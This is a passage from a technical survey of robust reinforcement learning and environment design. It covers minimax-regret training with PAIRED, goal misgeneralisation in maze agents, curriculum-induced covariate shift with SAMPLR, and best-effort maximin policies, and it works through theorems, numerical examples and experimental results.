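A policy that is guaranteed to succeed can still earn less than another policy on the target. In another example from Dennis and colleagues, the agent cannot tell five levels apart. A steady policy earns 75 on all of them. Each of five other policies earns 0 on a different level and 100 on the other four. The steady policy has a largest regret of 25, against 100 for the others, so minimax regret selects it. If the five levels are equally likely, the others average 80, which is 5 more than the steady policy. Dennis and colleagues point out that at least one of the others averages 80 or more whatever the probabilities are, so the steady policy falls at least 5 short of the best policy on every possible target. Some of this shortfall comes from the ban on randomising. An agent that picks one of the five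 risky policies at random would average 80 on every level and have a regret of only 20, although it would fail one time in five.

### A training game for minimax regret

To train for regret, a program needs to know the best possible return on each level, and for a newly generated maze it usually doesn't. Dennis and colleagues get around this by training a second agent to serve as the standard of comparison. They call their method PAIRED, for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design. It trains three neural networks at once. The protagonist is the agent that the designer wants to use, the antagonist is the second agent, and the adversary builds the levels. In the maze task, the adversary places the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 blocks of wall. One round of training goes as follows:

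1. The adversary builds a level.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play several runs on it.
3. The program estimates the protagonist's regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates all three networks. The adversary and the antagonist receive the estimated regret as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

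If the adversary seals off the goal, both agents and the adversary receive a reward of 0. The adversary's reward is highest on levels that the antagonist solves and the protagonist doesn't.

Among those levels, the easiest give the adversary the highest reward. The maze reward is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed). With 250 steps allowed, an antagonist that needs 10 steps gets 0.964, and one that needs 100 steps gets 0.64. If the protagonist fails on both mazes, the adversary gains more from the shorter one. Once the protagonist learns to solve that maze, the adversary has to build a harder one, so the difficulty rises with the protagonist's skill.

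If training settles at a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its strategy alone. Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist then has a minimax-regret policy, provided the antagonist and the adversary also could not gain by changing their strategies together. The proof treats those two as one player whose gain is exactly the protagonist's loss, so the minimax theorem applies, as it did for the least favourable distribution.

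The condition on joint changes is necessary. Suppose there are two mazes, one easy and one hard, both agents can solve only the easy one, and the adversary always builds it. The adversary gains nothing by switching to the hard maze, because both agents fail there, and neither agent gains by learning the hard maze, because it never appears. No one can gain by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium, yet the protagonist has a large regret on the hard maze. Without the condition, Dennis and colleagues can prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist is weak. They also note that learning with several agents may never settle at an equilibrium.

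Their experiments are consistent with the theory. They tried two variants in which whichever agent was currently performing best was the antagonist, so that no fixed antagonist could coordinate with the adversary. Agents trained with either variant learned less complex behaviour and did worse on new mazes than those trained with the original method, but still did better than those trained against an adversary that minimises return.

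On a hand-designed maze called Labyrinth, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of trials, agents trained for worst-case return in 10%, and agents trained on random mazes in none. On a harder one called Maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the other two groups in none. These tests measure how well agents cope with difficult, unfamiliar layouts, but not target loss, because Dennis and colleagues had no ordinary distribution of mazes on which to compare the agents with the best possible policy.

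### A guarantee on every target

Abdel Sadek and colleagues connect worst-case regret to the target directly. Suppose that the policy observes which level it is on, and that its largest regret is within ε of the smallest achievable. Their Theorem 2 states that the policy is then ε-optimal on every distribution over the levels, including the target. The proof takes three steps:

- One policy can imitate every specialist, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is 0.
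- The trained policy is within ε of this, so its regret is at most ε on every level. Its average regret is then at most ε under any distribution.
- For observable levels average regret equals target loss, so the target loss is at most ε.

If the solution is exact, ε is zero and the policy loses nothing on any target. So when levels are observable, robustness and ordinary performance don't conflict in principle, and any loss comes from imperfect training. The maximin criterion doesn't guarantee this, even with observable levels and an exact solution, because of the hardest-level problem described above.

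The converse of the theorem also holds. A policy that is ε-optimal on every distribution over the levels has a worst-case regret of at most ε, because a distribution can put all its probability on any single level. A designer who wants to guarantee near-optimality without knowing the target distribution therefore has to control worst-case regret. If the target is known, controlling worst-case regret is more than the designer needs.

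An imperfect adversary weakens the guarantee gradually. If the adversary always finds levels whose regret is within η of the largest, the limit on the target loss becomes ε + η.

Training for expected return gives a narrower guarantee. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study this through goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a different goal from the intended one. In their example, a mouse trains in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, and it learns to run to the corner whether or not the cheese is there.

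Their Theorem 1 gives conditions under which this can happen. Let α be the share of training levels on which pursuing the wrong goal reduces the return, and let every return lie between 0 and 1. A policy that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 on those levels and nothing on the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. If α ≤ ε, the policy counts as ε-optimal, and training to that accuracy may stop there. If such levels make up a share β of the levels in deployment, and the policy loses more than C on each, its average loss in deployment is more than βC. With α = 0.01, β = 0.9 and C = 0.8, the average loss is at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.72 in deployment.

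The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not that it is likely. It is also not evidence against expected-return training when the target is the training distribution, because the corner-seeking mouse is ε-optimal there by construction. Minimax regret has an advantage if the target might shift, because the same ε bound holds on the old and new distributions. However, keeping regret below ε on every level is harder than keeping average loss below ε, so the ε that training reaches may be larger.

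### When the agent cannot see the whole level

If the agent can't tell levels apart, it can't imitate every specialist, and the smallest achievable worst-case regret is a positive number R⋆. A minimax-regret policy then has an average regret of at most R⋆ on any target distribution. In the fruit task from Jiang and colleagues, R⋆ is 30/13, or about 2.31. This bound on the target loss looks very loose, since the actual loss is 0.21 when the apple is correct 70% of the time.

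Most of that average regret is irreducible. Subtracting the irreducible regret on the target, I, gives Theorem 3 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues:

target loss ≤ ε + (R⋆ − I).

For the minimax-regret fruit policy, the limit depends heavily on the target:

| Chance that the apple is correct | Irreducible regret I | Limit R⋆ − I | Actual target loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2.10 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 10/13 | 2.31 | 0 | 0 |
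| 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 2.31 | 2.31 |

The last row shows that a designer cannot guarantee a loss smaller than 2.31 without knowing something about the target probabilities. If the apple is always correct, a policy designed for that case has no regret, while the minimax-regret policy loses the full 2.31.

The limit matches the loss in every row because the policy has the same regret on both levels. If its regret on the target's levels is below R⋆, the loss is smaller than the limit. The example with five indistinguishable levels, where R⋆ is 25, shows both ends of the range for a deterministic policy. When the target gives the five levels equal probabilities, I is 20 and the steady policy loses 5. If the target is a single level, I is 0 and the loss is 25.

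A large R⋆ may also come from a few levels that have little to do with the target. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) point out in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that minimax-regret policies can then differ widely on the common levels. The section "Robust policies that tie in the worst case" covers this problem.

### Experiments with rare levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three maze tasks. The agent sees the whole grid in each of them, so the guarantee for observable levels applies. In every task, a wrong goal and the right goal lead to much the same behaviour on common levels and to different behaviour on rare ones:

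- In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is in the top-left corner on common levels and anywhere in the maze on rare ones. The wrong goal is to reach the corner.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese lies on a dish on common levels and usually apart from it on rare ones. The wrong goal is to reach the dish, which also ends the run.
- In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns 1 for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Common levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key makes sense. Rare levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, and a mouse that collects keys for their own sake wastes time.

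The experiments varied the share of rare levels in the training distribution from 0.00001 to 0.1, with additional runs at 0 and 1. Training lasted 200 million steps, or 400 million for Keys and Chests. The evaluation after training measured each agent's average return on 256 rare levels.

The non-robust baseline was domain randomisation, which draws levels at random from the fixed training distribution. The experiments compared it with two methods that approximate minimax regret. Robust prioritised level replay keeps a store of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent only on those levels. It can find a rare level only by drawing one from the training distribution. ACCEL also makes small random changes to stored levels and keeps the altered versions that have high regret. In the main experiments, these changes could move walls or the mouse but could not turn a common level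 into a rare one.

Both regret methods need an estimate of the best possible return on a level. A practical estimator uses the highest return the agent has ever achieved there. For comparison, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also computed the exact value, using a shortest-path calculation in the cheese tasks and checking 21,600 possible collection orders in Keys and Chests.

| Task | Share of rare levels at which randomisation succeeds | Regret methods |
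|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | about 10% | All succeed at 1%, and some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a Dish | about 1% | Succeed at some shares where randomisation fails |
| Keys and Chests | about 10% | ACCEL with exact regret succeeds at every positive share; with estimated regret it does worse than randomisation |

With exact regret, ACCEL succeeded in all three tasks at every nonzero share of rare levels, down to one in 100,000. Level replay with estimated regret was the least reliable of the regret methods. Outside Keys and Chests, both methods trained the agent on a much higher share of rare levels than the training distribution contained, which explains their advantage. This over-sampling is harmless when the agent can see the level, but it can bias a policy that has to act on probabilities (see "Environments with features the agent cannot see").

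Every method except ACCEL with exact regret failed once rare levels became scarce enough. When the training distribution contained no rare levels, even that version had none to copy. Another variant of ACCEL, whose random changes could move the cheese or swap the numbers of keys and chests, still succeeded. The designer therefore does not need to know which levels are rare, but the training program must be able to produce them, and the reward must be correct on them.

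In Cheese on a Dish, randomisation eventually learned the right goal with a rare share of 0.001 when training continued past 200 million steps. At lower shares, it still did worse after 1,500 million steps than most regret methods did after 200 million. The longer runs matter for a fair comparison because the regret methods use more computation per training step. In the cheese tasks they took about 80 minutes per run, against 40 for randomisation, since they also have to play levels just to score them.

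The thresholds in the table depend on how the agent sees the maze. In Cheese on a Dish, the input repeated the dish's position six times and gave the cheese's position once, which made the wrong goal easier to learn. When the input gave the dish's position only once, all methods, including randomisation, were fairly reliable even when rare levels were very scarce. Designers therefore can't assume that a threshold of 1% or 10%, found with one task and one form of input, will hold for other problems.

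### Errors in the estimate of regret

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret scored lower than plain randomisation on rare levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute this to the estimate of the best possible return. Rare levels in this task have only three chests, so an agent that wanders collecting keys is unlikely to get a high return by luck. Its best return so far is therefore well below the best possible return, which makes its regret look small.

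Suppose the best possible return on a rare level is 2.9, while the agent has never earned more than 2.0 and now earns 1.9. Its true regret is 1.0, but its estimated regret is 0.1. A common level with an estimated regret of 0.3 would take priority, although the agent has less to learn there. ACCEL then fills its store with altered copies of such common levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that this is why ACCEL did worse than level replay, which can't make copies.

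If the regret estimate is off by at most b on every level, the level with the highest estimate has a true regret within 2b of the largest, because the estimate may be b too high there and b too low on the worst level. The limit on the target loss then rises from ε to ε + 2b, by the result for imperfect adversaries. In the example above, b is at least 0.9, so the limit is at least 1.8 in a task where the best return is 2.9.

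In PAIRED, a weak antagonist makes the regret estimate too low, just as a poor record of past returns does. The estimate can also be too high because it compares the antagonist's best run with the protagonist's average. If returns vary from run to run, the estimate will be positive even when the two policies are identical.

### Scores on the common levels

If the target distribution resembles the training distribution, any return lost to robustness would show up on the common levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found no sign of a large loss there. In both cheese tasks, randomisation and every regret method achieved a high return on common levels, whatever the share of rare levels in training. The same was true in Keys and Chests, except for agents trained only on rare levels, which had never seen a level with few keys and many chests. But the agents the team trained for worst-case return failed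 on common levels too.

These scores are average returns, not gaps to the best possible return, so they rule out a large target loss but don't establish a small ε. They fit the theory, which predicts no conflict when the agent sees the whole level, but the theorem can't guarantee them for the trained agents. In one test, Abdel Sadek and colleagues placed the cheese at each of 122 positions in the same maze, and some of the regret-trained agents had blind spots, positions where they regularly failed to reach it. An agent that never reaches the cheese at one position has a regret near 1 on that level, so its worst-case regret is also near 1, and the theorem doesn't rule out its losing nearly everything on the target. In practice the blind spots covered only some of the rare levels and the agents did well on the common ones, but the designer could learn this only by testing the agents on the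 common levels.

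## Environments with features the agent cannot see

In the maze tasks from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the agent could see the whole grid, so training on far more rare levels than the target contains did no harm. Jiang and colleagues give a contrasting example of a self-driving car that can't spot ice in advance and will rarely meet it on the target. A training program that selects for difficulty will tend to choose icy roads. If the car could see the ice, it would learn to slow down for it and drive normally elsewhere, whatever the share of icy roads in training. Because it can't, it has to choose a speed based on the odds of ice, which it learns from the training roads, so it may drive slowly even in fair weather.

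Jiang and colleagues call this problem curriculum-induced covariate shift. A curriculum is the selection of levels the agent trains on, and a covariate shift is a difference between the inputs in training and in use.

### Learning the wrong odds

Suppose a road is either clear or icy and the driver picks one speed for the whole trip. Driving fast returns 10 on a clear road and −20 on an icy one, while driving slowly returns 6 on both. If the chance of ice is p, driving fast returns 10 − 30p on average, so it is better when p is below 2/15, or about 13%.

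If 5% of the target roads are icy, driving fast returns 8.5. If half of the training roads are icy, the driver learns to go slowly and earns 6 on the target, 2.5 less than driving fast would. Too little ice in training can also lower the return. If 20% of the target roads are icy but only 5% of the training roads are, the driver learns to go fast and earns 4, where driving slowly would earn 6.

A program that selects levels by regret can push the driver back and forth between these errors. A fast driver has a regret of 26 on an icy road, so the program supplies icy roads until the driver slows down. A slow driver has a regret of 4 on a clear road and none on an icy one, so the program then switches to clear roads. In equilibrium, 2/15 of the training roads are icy, which makes the two speeds equally good, and the driver goes fast 2/15 of the time. This minimax-regret policy loses about 2.2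 on the target with 5% ice.

### When the shift is harmless

Let τ be the history, meaning everything that the agent has observed and done so far in a run, and let θ be the hidden parameter. The expected return from this point on is

V(π | τ) = the sum over θ of P(θ | τ) × V(π; τ, θ).

V(π; τ, θ) is the expected return if the hidden parameter is θ. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability P(θ | τ) is proportional to P(θ) × L(τ | θ), where P(θ) is the probability of θ on the target and L(τ | θ) is the chance that θ would produce the observations in τ. A curriculum replaces P(θ) with Q(θ), the share of training levels with that value. L and V don't change, because both take θ as given.

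Now suppose that only one value, θ⋆, could have produced the history. Then L(τ | θ) is zero for every other value, the posterior puts all its probability on θ⋆, and the sum reduces to V(π; τ, θ⋆) under both P and Q. (Jiang and colleagues wrote that L must equal 1 at θ⋆. Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, his doctoral thesis, corrects this to any positive value.) The argument therefore has two conditions:

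- The history determines the hidden parameter.
- The curriculum and the target share support, meaning that the same values of θ have positive probability under both. If training never includes ice, the agent has no experience from which to learn what to do after a skid.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Raising the share of icy roads from 5% to 10% leaves the driver's best speed unchanged. Jiang and colleagues count a shift as a problem only if it changes the optimal policy after some history.

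The effect can depend on the history. Suppose the car has a thermometer that reads "cold" on 80% of icy roads and 20% of clear ones. With 5% ice, the chance of ice is about 17% after a cold reading, so the driver should go slowly, and 1% after a warm one, so the driver should go fast. With 50% ice in training, those chances are 80% and 20%, and the driver learns to go slowly after both readings. The shift does no harm after a cold reading, but it makes the driver ignore the useful information in a warm one.

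The conditions describe optimal policies, but a trained network can pick up a bias even when it sees everything it needs. *Connect the Dots* (2026), which trains language models to adapt their actions to the current context, analyses a small task with two visible contexts and two actions. A standard policy-gradient algorithm provably learns to use the context if the two contexts are balanced enough in training. If one context is too common, the policy learns a general preference for the action that suits that context and does poorly outside the training distribution.

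### The cost of acting on the wrong odds

The argument used earlier for targets close to the least favourable distribution also limits the loss here. If a fraction d of the probability must move to turn the training odds Q into the target odds P, any policy's average return changes by at most d times its range of returns across the hidden values. The learned policy is at least as good under Q as the target-optimal policy, so its average return under P is at most d times the sum of the two policies' ranges below the optimum.

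In the fruit task, the best choice changes from the banana to the apple when the apple's share of the training levels rises above 10/13. If the share is 0.7 on the target and 0.8 in training, the agent chooses the apple and loses 0.9 on the target. The two policies have ranges of 10 and 3, so the limit on this loss is 0.1 × (10 + 3) = 1.3.

An agent that doesn't optimise exactly for its odds may lose more when those odds are wrong. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) studies Thompson sampling, in which the agent repeatedly draws a guess about the environment from its current beliefs and takes the action that would be best if the guess were right. Over H steps, with average rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that starts from the wrong odds earns at most 2H²d less than one that starts from the right odds.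 The paper proves that this bound is tight up to a constant factor in the worst case. With H = 10 and d = 0.01, the bound allows a loss of 2 out of 10. For an agent that is exactly optimal under the wrong odds, the simple argument limits the loss to 0.2.

An agent can correct wrong odds over a long run, but only if it collects the evidence it needs. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) describes an agent that chooses repeatedly between safe options, which succeed half the time, and risky ones, which succeed either 75% or 25% of the time. The two kinds of risky option are equally likely, but the agent believes that the chance of the better kind is only 1/T², where T is the number of rounds. Under Thompson sampling, the chance that it ever tries a risky option is then of the order of 1/T. With a single risky option, it loses about 1/8 of a success per round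 on average compared with an agent that knows which kind it faces, however long the run lasts. The agent's beliefs share support with the truth, but it is unlikely to try the risky options that would reveal the hidden parameter.

### Choosing hard levels while keeping the target odds

The simplest remedy is to stop the training program from controlling the hidden parameter. The program still chooses the shape of the track, but it samples the ice from the target distribution. Jiang and colleagues call this naive grounding. The agent learns the correct probability of ice but gets little practice on it.

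A designer could instead let the program choose icy roads, then weight the training runs to correct the odds. If 5% of roads in the target distribution are icy but 50% of those in training are, each icy run gets a weight of 0.1 and each clear run a weight of 1.9. This restores the average over the target but also cancels the extra emphasis on ice.

The method that Jiang and colleagues propose, SAMPLR (Sample-Matched Prioritized Level Replay), keeps the emphasis and corrects the odds within each history. It builds on robust prioritised level replay, the method that trains only on stored levels with high estimated regret. The quantity to maximise is

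U_D(π) = the average of V(π | τ) over histories τ from D,

where D is the distribution of histories in training and V(π | τ) uses the target odds. The curriculum thus determines which situations the agent practises in, while the target distribution determines what is likely to happen next. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The program either draws a new level or picks a stored one, favouring high estimated regret. On a new level, the agent plays without learning so that the program can score it.
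2. On a stored level, a belief model calculates the posterior over the hidden parameter at each step, starting from the target odds and using the history so far.
3. The program draws a value from this posterior and puts it into a second simulator, which otherwise copies the state of the first.
4. The agent acts in the second simulator, which returns a reward and a next state. Jiang and colleagues call this a fictitious transition.
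5. The learning algorithm updates the policy from the fictitious transitions, and the program uses them to rescore the level.

In the driving task, each track has its own ice rate. In the target distribution, this rate follows a Beta(1, 15) distribution with a mean of 1/16, or about 6%. After N₁ icy and N₀ clear road tiles, the posterior is Beta(1 + N₁, 15 + N₀). If 10 of the first 20 tiles are icy, the expected rate on the remaining tiles is 11/36, or about 31%. If all 20 are clear, it is 1/36, or about 3%. Choosing icy tracks therefore gives the agent practice in driving after a lot of ice, without teaching it that most roads are icy.

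SAMPLR estimates the regret score in step 5 using positive value loss, which is based on how far the agent's returns exceed its own predictions. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) lists this measure among the common substitutes for exact regret. Jiang warns that the score tends to be too low while the agent is still performing badly, and that it can be positive even for an optimal agent. Hidden features make the second error more likely, because an optimal driver will still get higher returns than it predicted on a lucky run.

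### Robust ε-Bayes optimality

Jiang and colleagues prove a guarantee that is stronger than ordinary ε-optimality on the target. Let U_θ(π) be the average of V(π | τ) over the histories that policy π meets on level θ. The level determines the histories, but the value of each history still comes from the target posterior. A policy π is robustly ε-Bayes optimal if, for every level θ that the target can produce and every other policy π′,

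U_θ(π) ≥ U_θ(π′) − ε.

Ordinary ε-optimality limits only the average loss over the target distribution. If an agent loses 0.5 on a recognisable level that makes up 1% of the target, and nothing elsewhere, its target loss is 0.005. It is therefore ε-optimal on the target for ε = 0.01, but robustly ε-optimal only if ε is at least 0.5. Averaging the robust inequality over the target gives the ordinary one, so a robustly ε-optimal agent has a target loss of at most ε.

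The robust property doesn't imply a low worst-case regret. In the fruit task, the agent's history is the same on both levels until it eats, so the target-optimal policy is robustly Bayes optimal with ε = 0. If the apple is correct 90% of the time, that policy always eats the apple and has a regret of 10 on the banana level, while the minimax-regret policy has a worst-case regret of 2.31. Jiang and colleagues write that SAMPLR retains the minimax-regret property of level replay, but the example shows that this can only be true if regret is measured against the best policy that acts on the target odds, rather than against a specialist. The guarantee covers rare situations that the agent can recognise, but not an unlucky draw of a feature it can't see.

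### What the proof needs

Theorem 1 of Jiang and colleagues considers a policy π⋆ that is within ε of optimal on D̂, the histories it meets on the levels where its regret is highest. The theorem concludes that π⋆ is robustly ε-Bayes optimal. Let π̄ be an optimal policy under the target odds. The proof is one line:

U_θ(π̄) − U_θ(π⋆) ≤ U_D̂(π̄) − U_D̂(π⋆) ≤ ε.

The first inequality holds if the program has selected the levels with the highest regret, because the shortfall on any other level then can't be larger. The second inequality is the assumption.

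Whether the first inequality holds depends on how the program measures regret. Suppose an agent always eats the banana, which is optimal on the target, and so has a regret of 3 whenever the apple is correct. It also falls short of π̄ by 2 in a fully visible maze. If the program ranks levels by regret against a specialist, it keeps choosing the apple level, where the agent has nothing left to learn. The shortfall from π̄ is 0 on that level but 2 in the maze, so the inequality fails. The inequality holds only if the program ranks levels by shortfall from π̄. SAMPLR comes closer to this by scoring fictitious transitions, but it still relies on an estimate.

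The proof has a second gap. The left-hand expression evaluates π̄ on the histories that π̄ itself meets, while the middle one evaluates it on those that π⋆ meets. These can differ a lot. For example, if π⋆ never gets through the first door of a building, D̂ contains no histories from the rooms behind it. The proof does not justify the comparison in such cases.

The theorem also assumes that training has reached an approximate equilibrium. Jiang notes in his thesis that theory doesn't guarantee this for level replay. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) has since provided an algorithm that provably converges when the agent and the level selector have exactly opposed objectives. It outperformed earlier methods in two of three environments. However, a program that converges on the wrong odds still needs a correction.

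SAMPLR makes three further assumptions. The first is that the program can reset the simulator to any given state, which Jiang and colleagues consider nearly always possible in practice. Otherwise, the program would have to learn a model of the environment, whose errors would affect the fictitious transitions.

The second is that the designer knows the target distribution of the hidden parameter. Jiang and colleagues suggest estimating it from samples if necessary, and warn that a biased estimate leads to a biased policy, for example when the hidden parameter describes the demographics of users. In the two-speed example, suppose a designer estimates 5% ice but the true figure is 20%. Correct training on the estimate teaches the driver to go fast, at a loss of 2. The minimax-regret driver, who needs no estimate, loses only about 0.27. If the estimate is right, the driver trained on it loses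 nothing and the minimax-regret driver loses about 2.2. SAMPLR is therefore a good choice when the designer knows the target distribution, but without that knowledge it lacks the main advantage of minimax regret.

The third assumption is that the belief model is exact. In the experiments, the program counted the icy and clear tiles directly and used a perfect second simulator. Jiang and colleagues chose this design to separate the effect of the correction from errors in a learned model, so the results don't show how accurate a learned belief model would have to be.

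### The fruit experiment

Jiang and colleagues published both of their experiments in 2022, and Jiang's thesis reports the same figures. In the first, the agent had to cross up to eight rooms before it reached the apple and the banana. Locked doors separated the rooms, and the agent had to learn to kick them open, sometimes with several kicks. Kicking a wall by mistake reduced its health and could kill it. Each run lasted at most 250 steps. The rewards were the same as in the two-fruit example, and the apple was again correct with probability 0.7.

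The team trained each agent for 200 million steps and repeated each method ten times. Plain randomisation, which draws levels from the target distribution, gave the agent the right odds for which fruit was correct but too little help with the doors. Uncorrected level replay controlled both the number of rooms and the correct fruit, and it performed worst. Level replay with naive grounding controlled only the number of rooms. Its agents solved levels with more rooms than the other agents did, and they learned to choose the banana whenever they reached the fruit.

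As the regret game predicts, the share of training levels with a correct apple swung widely under uncorrected replay, because levels where the agent's less preferred fruit was correct had more regret. The experiments also used target probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3. The damage was smaller when the target probability was further from 10/13 (0.7 is about 0.07 away and 0.3 is about 0.47 away), because the curriculum then had to distort the odds more to change the best choice.

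Wrong odds may not cause all of the damage, since a constantly changing training distribution can itself make learning harder. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) studies whether techniques that stabilise optimisation help an agent keep adapting as its curriculum changes. Such techniques might reduce the effect of these changes on learning, but the agent would still lack information about which fruit is more likely on the target distribution.

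The experiment also can't distinguish SAMPLR from naive grounding, because the two methods coincide in this environment. The correct fruit affects only the final reward, so the fictitious transitions are the same as the real ones until the end of the run.

### The icy-road experiment

The second experiment does separate them, because ice affected the car throughout the run. The agent saw a bird's-eye image of the car and the nearby track, but the image did not show the ice. The car could not accelerate or brake on icy tiles. The agent earned 1,000 divided by the number of tiles for each tile it visited and lost 0.1 per step, so its score depended on both distance and speed.

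Each agent trained for 5 million steps on randomly generated tracks. The team then tested it on models of Formula 1 circuits, which are longer and more complex, first with ice rates drawn from the target distribution and then with fixed rates. The figures are average returns with standard errors over ten training runs:

| Ice rate in the test | Plain randomisation | Uncorrected level replay | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
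|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn from the target | 581 ± 23 | 543 ± 21 | 618 ± 6 | 616 ± 6 |
| 0.2 | 332 ± 63 | 323 ± 60 | 363 ± 15 | 393 ± 13 |
| 0.4 | 95 ± 41 | 43 ± 38 | 75 ± 39 | 195 ± 11 |
| 0.6 | −76 ± 24 | −115 ± 12 | −79 ± 25 | −1 ± 17 |
| 0.8 | −131 ± 11 | −151 ± 6 | −139 ± 9 | −111 ± 7 |

On the target, the scores of SAMPLR and naive grounding are too close to tell apart. SAMPLR's lead of 73 over uncorrected replay is more than three standard errors, which is good evidence that the correction helps. Its lead of 35 over plain randomisation is only about one and a half standard errors. Nobody computed the best possible return on these tracks, so the scores don't give a target loss, but they do show that the extra practice on ice reduced return little or not at all compared with naive grounding.

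The benefit of that practice appears at higher ice rates. At a rate of 0.4, SAMPLR scored 120 more than naive grounding. Jiang and colleagues report that its advantage at 0.4 and 0.6 is significant at p < 0.001, although the standard errors in the table suggest somewhat weaker evidence for the advantage over naive grounding. Under the Beta(1, 15) distribution, fewer than one track in 2,000 has an ice rate above 0.4. A gain of 120 on those tracks would add less than 0.1 to the average return on the target, so a designer who compared the agents only on that average would miss it.

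Uncorrected replay exposed the agent to less ice than plain randomisation did, so it did not fail in the way the self-driving example suggests. Jiang and colleagues think this is because ice-free tracks allow higher returns, and regret grows with them. The agent therefore probably learned to be too bold, though the team measured its exposure to ice, not its caution. Although the method is meant to produce robust agents, it scored lowest on the target and at every higher ice rate.

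Some experimental details affect how far the comparison generalises. The team chose the training settings for each method on three of the Formula 1 circuits with an ice rate of 0.2, so those circuits were not entirely new in the final test. SAMPLR took 42 hours per run, and the other methods took about 24. However, the level-replay methods made only half as many policy updates as plain randomisation, because they used half of the episodes just to score levels.

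A more serious mismatch with the theory is that the driving agent had no memory. The proof that SAMPLR leads to optimal behaviour on the target assumes that the policy can choose its action separately for every history. The fruit agent's recurrent network could retain information from earlier steps, but the driving agent's network responded only to the current image, so it couldn't count the icy tiles it had crossed.

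An agent without memory can still act on the wrong odds, even if every posterior is exact. Suppose the same image can follow either 20 clear tiles or 20 tiles of which 10 were icy, so that the expected ice rate ahead is 3% or 31%. The average rate is about 4% if the first history makes up 95% of cases, as on the target, but about 17% if the curriculum makes the two histories equally common. In the two-speed example, raising the chance of an icy road from 4% to 17% would be enough to make the driver choose the slow speed. The score of 616 suggests that this effect was small in the experiment, but the theorem can't explain why.

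## Robust policies that tie in the worst case

A worst-case criterion ranks policies by a single number, so two policies can tie even if one of them earns far more on the target. The motionless mouse in the sealed-off mazes was an extreme case. Choosing the tied policy that does better on the target lowers the target loss without changing the worst-case guarantee. But standard solvers and training methods return whichever tied policy they happen to find.

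### Two actions with the same worst case

Abate and colleagues show the problem in a model with two states, s₁ and s₂. The agent starts in s₁, where it earns nothing and has two actions. Action a₁ takes it to s₂ with probability ξ, and action a₂ does so with probability 2ξ. Otherwise it stays in s₁. At each step in s₂, it earns 1 and has a 50% chance of returning to s₁. The uncertainty set allows any ξ from 0 to 0.5, and γ is 0.9.

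Let p be the agent's chance of moving from s₁ to s₂ at each step. The returns V₁ and V₂ from the two states satisfy

V₁ = 0.9 × [pV₂ + (1 − p)V₁]

V₂ = 1 + 0.9 × [0.5V₁ + 0.5V₂],

which gives V₁ = 0.9p / (0.055 + 0.09p).

If ξ is 0, neither action ever leads out of s₁, so every policy has a worst-case return of 0 and is a maximin policy. If ξ is 0.25 on the target, always choosing a₁ gives p = 0.25 and a return of about 2.90, while always choosing a₂ gives p = 0.5 and the optimal return of 4.50. These two maximin policies therefore have target losses of 1.60 and 0. The limit J⋆ − W(π_R) is 4.50 for both, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

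Since V₁ rises with p, a₂ is better than a₁ in every model except ξ = 0, where they are equal. (A figure caption in the preprint by Abate and colleagues names a₁ as the better choice, and so does one sentence of the published version. The equations support a₂.)

### Dominance and best effort

One policy strictly dominates another if it earns at least as much in every model in the uncertainty set and more in at least one. Abate and colleagues call a policy best-effort if no other policy strictly dominates it. In the example, always choosing a₂ strictly dominates every other policy, so it is the only best-effort policy.

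Replacing a policy with one that dominates it can't increase the target loss for any target in the set, so a designer can make this change without knowing the target probabilities.

Abate and colleagues prove that if the uncertainty set is s-rectangular, at least one maximin policy is best-effort. Any policy that dominates a maximin policy has a worst-case return at least as high, so it is also a maximin policy. The rest of the proof shows that a sequence of policies, each dominating the one before, always has an upper limit that some policy attains.

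Operations researchers had already studied such ties in problems without sequential decisions. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) defines "Pareto optimal" solutions to robust linear programs, and its definition matches that of a best-effort maximin policy. *Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization* gives methods that find such solutions by solving problems of the same complexity as the original robust problem, and tests the methods on portfolios, inventories and project plans.

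### Computing a best-effort maximin policy

The algorithm from Abate and colleagues starts with all the maximin policies and removes candidates until one is left or the tests run out:

1. Find the maximin policies by robust value iteration, the repeated updating described for rectangular sets. If there is only one, it is best-effort.
2. Keep the policies with the highest return under the most favourable model in the set. If only one remains, it is best-effort, because every other maximin policy earns less in that model.
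3. Otherwise, take any remaining policy and find its worst model and its best model. Keep the policies with the highest return in the worst model and, among those, the highest return in the best model.
4. In each state, keep the choices for which the return rises fastest as the probabilities start to move from the worst model towards the best one.
5. If there is still a tie, keep the choices for which the return rises most slowly on arrival at the best model. Return any policy that remains.

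Steps 4 and 5 compare policies that earn the same return at both ends of the line between the two models. Between those ends, a policy earns more if its return rises quickly at the start or has nearly levelled off by the end. In the two-state example, either step 2 or step 4 would be enough. At ξ = 0.5, always choosing a₂ earns 6.21 and always choosing a₁ earns 4.50. Near ξ = 0, the return rises twice as fast with a₂ as with a₁.

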